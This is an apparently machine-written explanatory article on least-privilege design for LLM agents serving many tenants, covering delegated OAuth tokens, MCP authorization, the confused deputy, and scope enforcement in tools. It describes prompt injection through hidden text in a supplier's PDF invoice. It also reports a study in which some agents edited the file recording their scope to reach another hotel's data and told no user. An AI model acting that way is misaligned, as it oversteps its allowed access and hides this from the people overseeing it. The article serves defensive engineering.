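# Least-privilege design for LLM applications that serve many users with one shared model

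## What users of one model share, and what least privilege requires

Many companies build products on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text, and give those products access to private records. The products look up invoices, search contracts or send email for their users. Usually one model serves every customer. A tenant is a customer whose data must be kept separate from other customers' data, and may be an organisation with many users or a single person. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read data and take actions. Least-privilege design means that an agent working for one user holds only that user's credentials, data and permissions, even while thousands of other people are using the same model.

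A bookkeeping service might have 400 client firms, each of them a tenant. Dana, an outside accountant hired by twelve of the firms, may see those twelve sets of books, and this morning she is working on one. Omar works at a single firm and may see only that firm's books. A user's entitlement is everything the user may reach, which is twelve firms' books for Dana and one firm's for Omar. Scope is the part of an entitlement in force for one session or request. Dana's scope this morning should be only the firm she is working on.

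### One request, from sign-in to memory

Suppose Dana asks which supplier invoices are overdue. She has already signed in through an identity system that all users share, and the resulting session belongs only to her.

Application code now assembles the context, the text that the model will read. It contains the service's standing instructions, which are the same for everybody, then Dana's question, the earlier turns of her conversation and perhaps notes from previous sessions. The code also searches a retrieval index, a searchable store of document passages, and adds the best matches. One index may well hold the documents of all 400 firms. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that search methods rank passages by relevance and ignore permission, so even without an attack, another firm's invoice can rank first because it fits the question best.

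The context then goes to a model server, where requests from many tenants share processors, a pool of memory and the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

The model's output is a request to use a tool, such as a search for invoices with the status "overdue". A tool server, the program that carries out these requests, runs the search against the database. It needs a credential to do this, very often a service account that belongs to the application rather than to any user and has access to every tenant's rows. The result goes back into the context and the model runs again, sometimes many times before Dana sees an answer.

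Finally, the agent may save information for later sessions. If it writes to a store that all users share, it can leak one user's information to another weeks later. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an agent that serves a research group and records one member's preferred crystallography methods in a common "playbook". A colleague later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished research direction.

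### One model, many agent instances

Most of what has to be separate in that sequence is in the agent instance, which is everything around the model that serves one user or session: the context, credentials, tools, files and running process. Dana and Omar can each have their own instance while sharing the same weights. The model's output for Dana depends on those weights, which ordinary serving does not change, and on the context it receives. If nobody trained the model on Omar's records and they never enter Dana's context, a correctly working server cannot put them in her answer.

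Arceo and Narsing build their design on this. They treat the model as untrusted because it may reveal any text it receives, so they check permissions before building the context. Copying the whole stack for each tenant requires a separate deployment of every model for every tenant, whereas sharing requires only one deployment per model. With 400 firms and two models, that is 800 deployments compared with two. Their guarantee covers only the construction of the context, not what a model learned in training, and their threat model excludes side channels such as timing and caches.

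### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

On the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, many people ran programs on one machine, much as many users now share one model. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting users of such machines from one another. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse.

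The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check authority at every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that matter for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Dana's sign-in at nine o'clock is therefore not enough to authorize a tool call at noon. The tool server has to establish that the call is hers and that the firm in question has not dismissed her since she signed in.

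The same list includes least common mechanism, the principle of minimizing the machinery that all users depend on, because every shared mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". A shared model server plainly violates this principle. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason for careful review. That seems the right approach to shared weights. The saving from sharing them justifies the violation, but the model server then needs that review.

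The standard name for what goes wrong without least privilege is the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also specify a file to receive debugging output, and one user specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

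No check failed, but the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability that the user had handed over, so the user could not make it write to a file for which he had no capability.

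A program is a confused deputy when it has more authority than the person making a request, and that person or an attacker gets it to use that authority on their behalf. An agent that runs on a service account fits this definition. When Omar asks for the payroll of a firm where he does not work, the tool server receives a credential that reaches all 400 firms, and the database returns the rows.

### Why the model cannot be the boundary

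An access control has to hold when someone is trying to defeat it. Keeping the service account and adding a standing instruction to read only the books of the user's own firm would be easy, but it would not meet that requirement, because current models would only mostly comply.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) defines a deputy as stochastic if it meets three conditions. It has authority over more than the current request and selects what to use; it makes that selection through a process with no guarantee of correctness, so that identical inputs may lead to different choices; and it receives instructions and data over a single channel. Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. Its code was fixed, and an engineer could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file.

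A deeper difficulty is that an application joins its own instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The markers that label a passage as coming from the system or the user are themselves tokens, as Bhattarai and Vu note, and an attacker can type them. Databases had the same weakness when applications pasted user input into commands. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database does not treat the data as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data within their input.

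From this, Bhattarai and Vu argue that any separation of commands from data that a model learns from content alone is forgeable, meaning that some attacker text will pass for a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. Their proof is a sketch, and "above zero" is a weak claim, since the probability might be tiny. They acknowledge that the result does not mean every deployment will be compromised, or that training and filters are useless. But even a small probability matters when a service handles many documents. If a filter misses one malicious document in a thousand and a thousand malicious documents arrive in a year, the service should expect about one successful attack that year, or more if attackers reuse the wording that worked.

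Testing cannot rule out failure either, because a run of clean trials only bounds the failure rate. In one arm of an experiment by Baig and colleagues, agents were under a standing instruction never to fetch another tenant's data. None of the 33 trials leaked data, but the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still extended to 10%.

Baig and colleagues go a little too far when they also claim that the single channel defeats the classical remedies for a confused deputy, including capabilities, because these assume a program that can tell instructions from data. If an agent holds a capability for only one firm, an attacker who confuses it gains nothing outside that firm. The remedy fails when the agent holds capabilities for twelve firms and injected text can influence which one it uses. Baig and colleagues conclude that the surplus authority should be taken out of the agent's reach and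 the check put in ordinary code that the agent cannot alter, which is consistent with this reading.

### Four sources of leakage

Data can pass from one tenant to another through a programming error, a malicious tenant, injected text, or an agent that oversteps without being told to. These causes call for somewhat different defences, and a design that stops one may do nothing about the others.

Programming errors can expose data without an attacker. A service with 30 tools and 20 tables has up to 600 places where a developer can forget the condition that restricts a query to one tenant. A query without that condition runs normally but returns other tenants' rows as well. Baig and colleagues warn of a subtler problem with database connections, which servers often keep open and reuse across requests. If a connection still carries Dana's scope when Omar's request uses it, it will return her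 clients' rows to him, even though every query is correct, and the audit log will not show the error.

An error of this kind in the layer that serves the model reached customers in 2026. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source engine for running models. Workers AI is Cloudflare's service for hosted models, and the KV cache is the working memory where a model server stores its computations on a request. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory pool used to process them had room for only 681,280. SGLang marked longer prompts as rejected and replaced them with a one-token placeholder, but it did not stop processing the requests. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), one group of machines then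 wrote a single page of memory, and another group read all the pages set aside for the prompt. The unwritten pages still held data from other customers' requests, because inference engines normally overwrite such pages rather than clear them.

Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that between August 27 and September 9, 155 responses contained other customers' data. Cloudflare had known about the mismatch before launch, but its tests checked status codes and streaming, not whether the answers were correct. The company found no evidence of deliberate exploitation. Tighter user credentials would have made no difference because the leak happened below the level where credentials are checked.

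A malicious tenant has a valid account and tries to get other people's data. If Omar were malicious, he could write questions to retrieve another firm's documents, type instructions meant to override the service's own, or bypass the official app and call the service's endpoints directly. Arceo and Narsing include both hostile queries and compromised clients among the adversaries that a design must withstand.

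Injected text, or prompt injection, is text placed where a model will read it and then treat it as an instruction. Its author need not be a customer. For example, a supplier sends one of Dana's clients a PDF invoice containing an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to fetch the bank details of every other firm. Dana never sees the instruction, but the agent reads it while acting with her authority, so checking that the user is honest does not help.

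The remaining source is an agent that exceeds its limits without being told to by a user or an attacker. Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel-management task in a session limited to one hotel, then asked for a comparison with another. The tool offered no way to name a second hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent used a command line to change or replace the file that recorded its scope, then called the tool again and got the data. None of the twelve told the user. Eleven were Gemini agents and one was a GPT agent; Claude and the newer GPT-5.6 models did not do it. The rate is weak evidence about production, because the agents could write to the plain-text scope file in the test, whereas the production system takes the scope from a signed token. But the trials show that an agent may try to work around a refusal, and that a scope limit gives little protection if the agent can edit it.

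### Blast radius

Since none of these sources can be ruled out, it makes sense to ask how much a single failure exposes. The blast radius is all the data and actions that one compromised or mistaken agent can reach. For data, Baig and colleagues write it as a union over tenants. If E(c) is the set of tenants that a credential c reaches, then

$$\text{Reachable}(c) = \bigcup_{t \in E(c)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

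or in words, every row of every tenant that the credential opens, whatever the user actually asked for. Suppose for simplicity that each firm in the bookkeeping service has 50,000 rows.

| Credential the agent holds | Firms reached | Rows reached | Share of all rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | 400 | 20,000,000 | 100% |
| Dana's own credential | 12 | 600,000 | 3% |
| A credential for Dana's current session | 1 | 50,000 | 0.25% |

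Real tenants differ in size. In the hotel database that Baig and colleagues studied, results for different tenants varied by several orders of magnitude. A count of firms can therefore badly misstate the exposure if one of Dana's twelve is far larger than the rest. Firms also need to be counted separately for each action, because a credential that can read twelve firms' books but pay bills for only one is much less dangerous than one that can pay bills for all twelve.

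For Omar, the last two rows of the table would be identical, and giving the agent his own credential is enough. Dana's case is harder because she is entitled to see the books of twelve firms. If injected text makes her agent request the books of another of her clients, a check against her entitlement correctly passes. Baig and colleagues' main security goal is that the agent, whatever it does, returns only rows from tenants within the user's entitlement. Meeting that goal reduces the radius from 400 firms to twelve. Reducing it to one requires fixing the firm for the session somewhere the agent cannot change it, which would prevent Dana from comparing two of her own clients in the same session, an ordinary task for an accountant.

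## Giving the agent the user's own credentials

The credential for an agent's tool calls is usually a service account, the user's own token or a delegated token.

With a service account, Dana's and Omar's requests reach the invoice service under the same identity, and only the application's code keeps them apart. With passthrough, the application forwards the token Dana received when she signed in, and each program forwards it to the next. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so every program that handles Dana's token can act as Dana wherever the token works.

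A delegated token is a short-lived credential that lets the agent act for one user within stated limits. An authorization server issues each token for a specific user, agent and destination.

| | Service account | User's token passed through | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller that the invoice service sees | The application | Dana | Dana, with the agent acting for her |
| Firms within reach | 400 | 12 | 1, if the token names one firm |
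| Where a stolen copy works | Wherever the account has access | Every service that accepts Dana's token | The invoice service, for a few minutes |
| Extra work for developers | Almost none | Little | Token exchange, plus a check in each tool server |

### Why MCP forbids passing tokens on

Many agents reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its authorization rules come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets one application use another on a person's behalf. In MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the application around the agent is the OAuth client, which presents access tokens, and the tool server is the resource server, which accepts them. The client must name the tool server when it requests a token, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for any other service. To call another service, such as a bank, the tool server must get a separate token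 from the bank's authorization server. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to forward the token it received from the client.

Suppose the tool server forwarded Dana's token to the bank anyway. The bank would have to accept tokens meant for the bookkeeping service, so a thief who stole one from either company could use it at both. The application around the agent would also hold a token that works at the bank directly, so it could bypass the tool server's rate limits, request checks and monitoring. The bank might log the wrong caller, which would make an incident harder to reconstruct. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives all of these as reasons for the ban. Obot's *MCP Token Security* describes a token for the sales software HubSpot that a client can also use on HubSpot directly, outside the tool server's logs and controls.

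The ban on token passthrough does not require delegation, though. A tool server can check Dana's token and then query the database with a service account that has access to all 400 firms' data, without breaking the ban. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the specification leaves developers to decide how a tool server calls other services for a user. The MCP repository has an open request for explicit support for token exchange. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and tool servers that run as local programs take their credentials from their environment instead.

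### A token exchange for Dana

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request that trades one token for another. Their document is a proposed internet standard, usually known as RFC 8693. Suppose Dana has picked firm 217 from a menu and asked which of its supplier invoices are overdue. Before the first tool call, application code that the model cannot alter sends the authorization server a request with these contents:

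| Field | Value for Dana's request |
|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed string that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | The token from Dana's sign-in |
| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the agent instance |
| `resource` | The address of the invoice tool server |
| `scope` | `invoices:read` |
| `firm` | `217` |

Each of the two tokens also needs a field stating its type. The standard has no field for a tenant, so `firm` is the bookkeeping service's own addition. AuthHero's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* documents a working version of the same idea, in which a backend service exchanges a user's broad token for one that covers a single organisation.

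The authorization server first checks the application's own ID and secret. Jones and colleagues warn that without this step, anyone holding a stolen token could trade it for others. The server then validates both tokens. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` field naming the parties allowed to act for her, and the server can check whether the agent is among them. Next it looks up its policy for the invoice tool server. Finally, it should confirm that firm 217 is still one of Dana's twelve. That last check is up to the bookkeeping service, because RFC 8693 leaves policy to each deployment, and a server that complies with it could still issue a token for all 400 firms.

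If a check fails, the server returns an error. Otherwise it returns a new token and its lifetime in seconds. Decoded, the token might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.books.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-instance-52" },
  "aud": "https://invoices.books.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "firm": "217",
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

Here `iss` is the authorization server, `sub` the user, `act` the agent and `aud` the audience, the only service that should accept the token. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs the whole token, so changing 217 to 218 would invalidate the signature. The tool server verifies the signature, audience and expiry time. It then takes the firm number from the token and ignores any that the model supplied.

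Jones and colleagues call it impersonation when the application leaves out the actor token. The new token then names only Dana, and the tool server cannot distinguish her from the agent. When the token names both, the log shows which of them made each call, and the tool server can give the agent fewer rights than Dana. The user belongs in the `sub` field and the agent in `act`. *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms* cites RFC 8693 for an example that puts the agent in `sub` and the tenant in `act`. A tool server that follows the standard would read this as the tenant acting for the agent.

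It is also better to request a separate token for each service. A token that lists several scopes and several services grants every scope at every service, so a token with three scopes and four services grants twelve combinations, some of which may be unintended.

### The intersection rule

The agent should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent itself may do and what the current task requires:

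$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose Dana may read invoices, edit invoices and read payroll at all twelve of her firms, and may pay bills at three of them, including firm 217. If each action at each firm counts as one permission, she has 39. The agent's developers let it read and edit invoices at any of the 400 firms and do nothing else, which makes 800 permissions. Dana and the agent share 24 permissions, which cover reading and editing invoices at her twelve firms. Answering Dana's question requires only one of these, reading invoices at firm 217.

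| Attempted call | Dana may | Agent may | Task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices at firm 217 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read invoices at another of Dana's firms | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay a bill for firm 217 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read invoices at Omar's firm | No | Yes | No | Refused |

The task limit alone would have stopped all three unwanted calls. The other two limits matter when the task itself is wrong, for example because a bug put the number of Omar's firm in the request.

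These limits can be set in different places. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* puts a broad upper limit on the role that the agent's service runs under. A temporary credential carries the limits for a single operation, and the service that holds the data checks the user's rights.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a checker that compares the permissions a call requires with those in force. The application translates each call into the resources and actions it involves. The checker then subtracts the granted permissions one at a time, separately for each action, and allows the call only if nothing is left over. If an agent may read the invoices for January and February but requests the whole first quarter, March is left over and the call fails. Permission to edit March's invoices would not help, because editing and reading are checked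 separately. The paper demonstrates the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These examples show that it can work, but they don't measure how often it would block legitimate requests in a busy service.

The hardest part is deciding what a task requires. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, argues that nobody can settle an agent's permissions at deployment, since the same agent may take different steps each time it runs. In Artis's design, the program that starts the agent declares what the task requires, and a credential broker compares this with a ceiling on the whole application's permissions. This works well if ordinary code declares the requirements, for instance from the menu where Dana picked a firm. If a language model declares them after reading an invoice with hidden instructions, an attacker can influence the declaration, and only the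 ceiling still limits the agent's permissions.

Some tasks turn out to need permissions that their token lacks. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool server then refuses the call and lists the missing scopes. Under the specification, the client requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. The token's scope therefore keeps growing over a long session. *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms* recommends exchanging the task's token for a separate one that covers the new operation, and leaving the original's scope unchanged. A separate token seems clearly better for an agent that reads untrusted documents, and it takes only one extra request.

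### Vaults and credential proxies

An agent that can run commands can read whatever its own process can read, including configuration files and environment variables. If any of these contain a token, injected text may get the agent to send it to an attacker. A token vault stores credentials encrypted outside the agent instance, and application code fetches one when a call needs it. A credential proxy keeps even the fetched copy away from the agent. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy, running as a separate process, adds the right token and forwards the request.

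The proxy has to identify the user from the connection, or from a key unique to the agent instance, because the agent could write any user's name in the request. It must also add a token only to requests for the service named in that token. Otherwise the agent could leak Dana's token by requesting a page from an attacker's server. The IDs that tool servers hand out for unfinished work, such as a shopping cart, pose a similar problem. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids tool servers from treating possession of such an ID as proof of identity, and recommends storing the ID with the user ID from the verified token.

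A proxy prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. Injected text can still make the agent send harmful requests, and the proxy will attach Dana's token to them, so the token's permissions need to be narrow as well. Artis also protects against theft by binding each token to a private key, which makes a copy of the token useless by itself. But the agent holds the key in that design, so an attacker who controls the agent's process may get both. Keeping the key in the proxy would avoid this. On cloud machines, agents may also be able to get the machine's own credentials from a local address called the instance metadata service. *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms* recommends blocking access to it.

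### The Salesloft Drift theft

A store of tokens is a valuable target. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that many businesses put on their websites. Customers connected it to other software, often Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift had OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's tokens (McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*). From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They also had refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Google's investigators reported that the intruders were looking for more credentials in the data, such as keys to Amazon's cloud (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift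 OAuth token theft campaign*). A Google analyst counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations and said that a Python tool had automated the copying (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*).

On August 20 Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce so that the existing tokens would stop working. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the notice did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google published its warning on August 26 and found that the theft had not involved any flaw in Salesforce's platform. According to Field Effect, a security company, all Drift connections to Salesforce were also revoked on August 20. But the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on August 9. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable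 data theft across integrations* therefore advised customers to replace the credentials for every application they had connected to Drift.

None of these accounts describes an attack on Drift's language model. Separate tokens for each customer limit what a confused agent can do while working for one of them, but help little when a thief takes the whole collection. Shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped much either, since the thieves had refresh tokens. Binding the tokens to keys that never left separate hardware would have made the stolen copies useless. A limit on how many customers' records one process could read in an hour might have slowed the copying if the thieves had had to go through Salesloft's own proxy.

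### Expiry, revocation and scheduled work

In the exchange that Jones and colleagues define, the new token does not depend on the old one. If a client firm dismisses Dana at 11:02, a token delegated to her agent at 11:00 keeps working unless the service has a way to pass on the revocation. A short token lifetime limits the delay. Artis's default is five minutes, so Dana's agent would lose access by 11:05, when the application requests another token and the authorization server finds that the firm is no longer her client. AWS recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, which could leave the agent with access for most of an hour after the dismissal.

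Artis calculates that 100 agents with 15-minute tokens could leave tokens valid for 21,666 unnecessary hours a day. This assumes that each agent completes 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, which would take more than 33 hours. But the figure for a single task is correct, as the token stays valid for 13 minutes after the task ends.

If even five minutes is too long, the tool server can check the token with the authorization server at every call. This comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by complete mediation, but it adds a network request each time. Artis's design lets an administrator revoke one token or all the tokens of an agent, a task or a chain of agents, and specifies that revocation should take effect in under 30 seconds. If a token's lifetime is too short, long tasks fail when it expires. According to *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms*, teams often set a lifetime of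 one hour by habit, run into this problem, and then simply lengthen it. Renewing the token during the task is safer, provided that renewal cannot widen its scope.

Scheduled work is harder because there is no session to renew from. Suppose Dana wants the agent to draft payment reminders for firm 217 every Monday at 2 a.m. OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, and Jones and colleagues allow an exchange to produce one when the user will be absent. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to make such long-running work more common. But a service that keeps refresh tokens for thousands of users has the same problem Drift had.

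If a service must use a user's refresh token, the scheduler should hold it and keep it from the agent. Each Monday, the scheduler can check that the firm still employs Dana, then obtain a five-minute token limited to that firm and the actions the job requires. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as apps on a user's device, MCP also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. The server can then detect when a thief and the real client both try to use the same token.

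### When one agent calls another

Dana's agent may hand part of its work to a second agent that writes reminders. The second agent should get its own token through another exchange. That token's `sub` field still names Dana, its `act` field names the second agent, and another `act` field nested inside that one names the first. Each additional agent in the chain adds another nested `act` field.

Jones and colleagues allow a service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent. The token lists earlier agents in the chain only for information. A tool server therefore cannot refuse a request just because it passed through an untrusted agent, so the authorization server has to apply that policy when it issues the token.

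Each exchange can also remove permissions. If the first agent may read and edit invoices and the second needs only to read them, the second token should not permit editing. In Artis's design, permissions can only shrink along the chain, and every step leaves a signed record that a tool server can verify offline. RFC 8693 does not forbid an exchange from adding permissions, so the authorization server's policy must.

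Logs can omit the delegation chain even when the tokens are correct. *IAM Design for Multi-Tenant AI Platforms* describes systems in which the last service records only the platform's credential, so nobody can trace the call back to a user or a task. Passing a task ID along and recording it at every step fixes this. Chains that cross company boundaries remain an open problem. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few steps, but cannot properly express or limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly.

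### Standards in 2026

Most of the necessary standards are older than today's agents. Tabata counts six authorization changes in the July 2026 revision of MCP and says none introduced a fundamentally new concept. One of them requires clients to check that the authorization server named in a response, if one is named, is the intended server.

Companies can also use the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, which has been stable since June 18, 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026). It lets a company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in, decide which tool servers each employee may use. The provider issues a signed grant, which the client exchanges for an access token without showing the employee a consent screen. The extension's documentation says that an administrator can revoke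 an employee's access everywhere at once, but that seems optimistic, because the client consults the identity provider only to get a grant, and a tool server may keep accepting an access token until it expires. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the grant and was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

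Other IETF drafts deal with agents directly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying OAuth and existing standards for identifying programs rather than creating a new protocol. A working group adopted the draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a new field to name the agent when a user grants permission, but that draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) comes closest to Dana's exchange. It combines user consent, tokens limited to one destination and one key holder, and token exchange to narrow access. It is an individual's proposal, so it isn't settled.

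The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage with agents. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), drew more than 600 formal responses. The project to demonstrate working systems was still in planning in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) did complete its general guidelines on protecting access tokens.

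A token cannot settle every access decision in advance. Dana's token permits reading invoices at firm 217, but the firm may have restricted one invoice since the authorization server issued the token. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification gives tool servers a common way to check such permissions with a separate policy service at the time of the call. Babeanu argues in *The missing piece in MCP Authorization* that MCP lacks this.

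### Where service accounts still make sense

Service accounts are simple and sometimes the only option. An old accounting package may offer one key for a whole company and no way to sign in as a particular person. Other jobs don't belong to any user, such as importing bank statements overnight or sending reminders that a firm wants to continue after Dana leaves. Running these jobs on an administrator's token would give the agent too much authority and put the wrong name in the log.

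The bookkeeping service can create a separate account for each of the 400 firms instead of one for all of them, so that a failed import exposes only the firm it was for. Managing 400 accounts takes more work, but software can do most of it. AWS recommends starting each role with no permissions, adding only those its tasks require, and setting a limit on its permissions that holds even if someone later loosens the role's policy. It also warns against responding to access errors by adding permissions without first asking whether the agent should have made that call.

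When users' requests go through a service account, another program has to apply each user's limits. Amazon's gateway for agents runs under a single role that covers all the services behind it, and passes on the user's identity so that those services can refuse what the user may not do. The old accounting package cannot make that check, so the gateway in front of it would have to. This gateway would have more authority than the people it serves, as Hardy's compiler did, but engineers can read and test its code, and they can set the firm in that code instead of letting the model choose it. The bookkeeping service's own database often needs a program to apply each user's limits too, because the tool server typically connects to it with one account for all users.

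## Fixing the user's scope in tools and databases

The tool server's database account can usually read all 400 firms' rows, so when Dana asks about overdue invoices at firm 217, some part of the system has to limit the query to that firm's rows. In the usual design, the agent specifies the firm and the server checks that Dana is allowed to see its data.

### A tool that takes the firm as an argument

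A tool server gives the model a name and a list of arguments for each tool. A typical invoice tool has one argument for the firm and another for the search:

```python
def list_invoices(user, firm_id, status):
    if firm_id not in entitlement(user):
        raise PermissionError
    return find_invoices(firm_id, status)
```

The server fills in `user` from Dana's sign-in, and the model fills in `firm_id` and `status`. The code has no bug, and Omar's agent gets an error if it requests invoices from any firm but his own. Dana's agent gets the invoices of firm 217, but it can also get those of her other eleven clients, one call at a time.

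Baig and colleagues trace this design to an assumption that held before language models. When Dana clicks on firm 217, a conventional program copies that number into the request. To send a different number, an attacker has to change the code or steal her credential. A language model generates the number from everything in its context, so hidden text in a supplier's PDF can make it send the number for a different client of Dana's, and the check will still pass.

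### Removing the argument

The alternative is a tool with no way to name a firm:

```python
def list_invoices(token, status):
    firm_id = verify(token)["firm"]
    return find_invoices(firm_id, status)
```

Application code attaches Dana's delegated token, and the model fills in only `status`. The server should reject any call that includes a `firm_id`. An attacker who completely controls the model can make this tool fetch her firm's paid invoices instead of its overdue ones, but not another firm's invoices.

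This is the first of five rules, or invariants, in the design that Baig and colleagues built for a hotel-management service:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| No tool has an argument that selects a tenant | Injected text chooses the tenant |
| Scope comes only from a signed token | A client or agent writes its own scope |
| A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter | A developer forgets the filter in a new tool |
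| Every joined table gets the same filter | A join returns another tenant's details |
| One function redacts personal data from all results | A new tool returns phone numbers that nobody needed |

Removing the argument is the easiest of these changes, but it is not enough on its own. A tool such as `get_invoice(invoice_id)` has no firm argument, but each invoice belongs to a firm, so the ID selects one indirectly. Only a filter on the query itself can block access to another firm's invoices. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap in a memory store, where lookup by ID checked the caller's tenant but not the caller's narrower scope until a fix in May 2026.

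The code that reads the token also needs care. In the hotel service, tokens list groups in the form `/tenants/217`. An early parser accepted any Unicode digit, so a group numbered in Arabic-Indic numerals would have looked different to an administrator but given access to the same hotel. The parser now accepts only 0 to 9. A proxy in front of the server also deletes any identity headers clients add. Baig and colleagues sent the deployed server seven kinds of request with missing or altered credentials, including a token with its scope widened but its signature unchanged, and the server refused them all. They did not test whether it accepts a valid token.

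### Choosing between Dana's firms

Dana still has to be able to switch firms. Baig and colleagues allow a separate tool that lists the tenants a user may see and lets the agent pick one, with a check on the server. This meets their security goal because the agent can access only what Dana is entitled to see. But it also lets the model choose the firm again, so injected text could make the agent select another firm and then call `list_invoices`, which would put all twelve firms back within reach.

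It is safer to let Dana pick a firm from a menu in the application and to issue a new token for that firm. If she wants to compare two clients, she ticks both, and the token covers both. An instruction hidden in one firm's invoice could then make the agent access the other firm's books, but not those of the remaining ten. The drawbacks are that Dana needs an extra click whenever she switches clients, and the agent cannot switch by itself during a task.

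The service should also log which firm each query was for. The hotel service's log records the tables that a query touched but not the tenant filter applied to them. A log like that would not show whether a query was for the right one of Dana's clients.

### What agents did with and without the argument

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. Each agent had a hotel task and a credential for three hotels, but its session concerned only one of them. The researchers tested one version of the tool with a hotel argument, one with the argument plus a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data, and one without the argument. They judged each trial from the tool server's log and ignored the agent's own account.

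In some trials the user made an ordinary-sounding request, saying he was preparing a comparison and wanted the same figures for a second hotel. The table shows the number of trials in which the tool returned the second hotel's data.

| Model | Hotel argument | Argument plus prompt rule | No hotel argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
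| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 56 |

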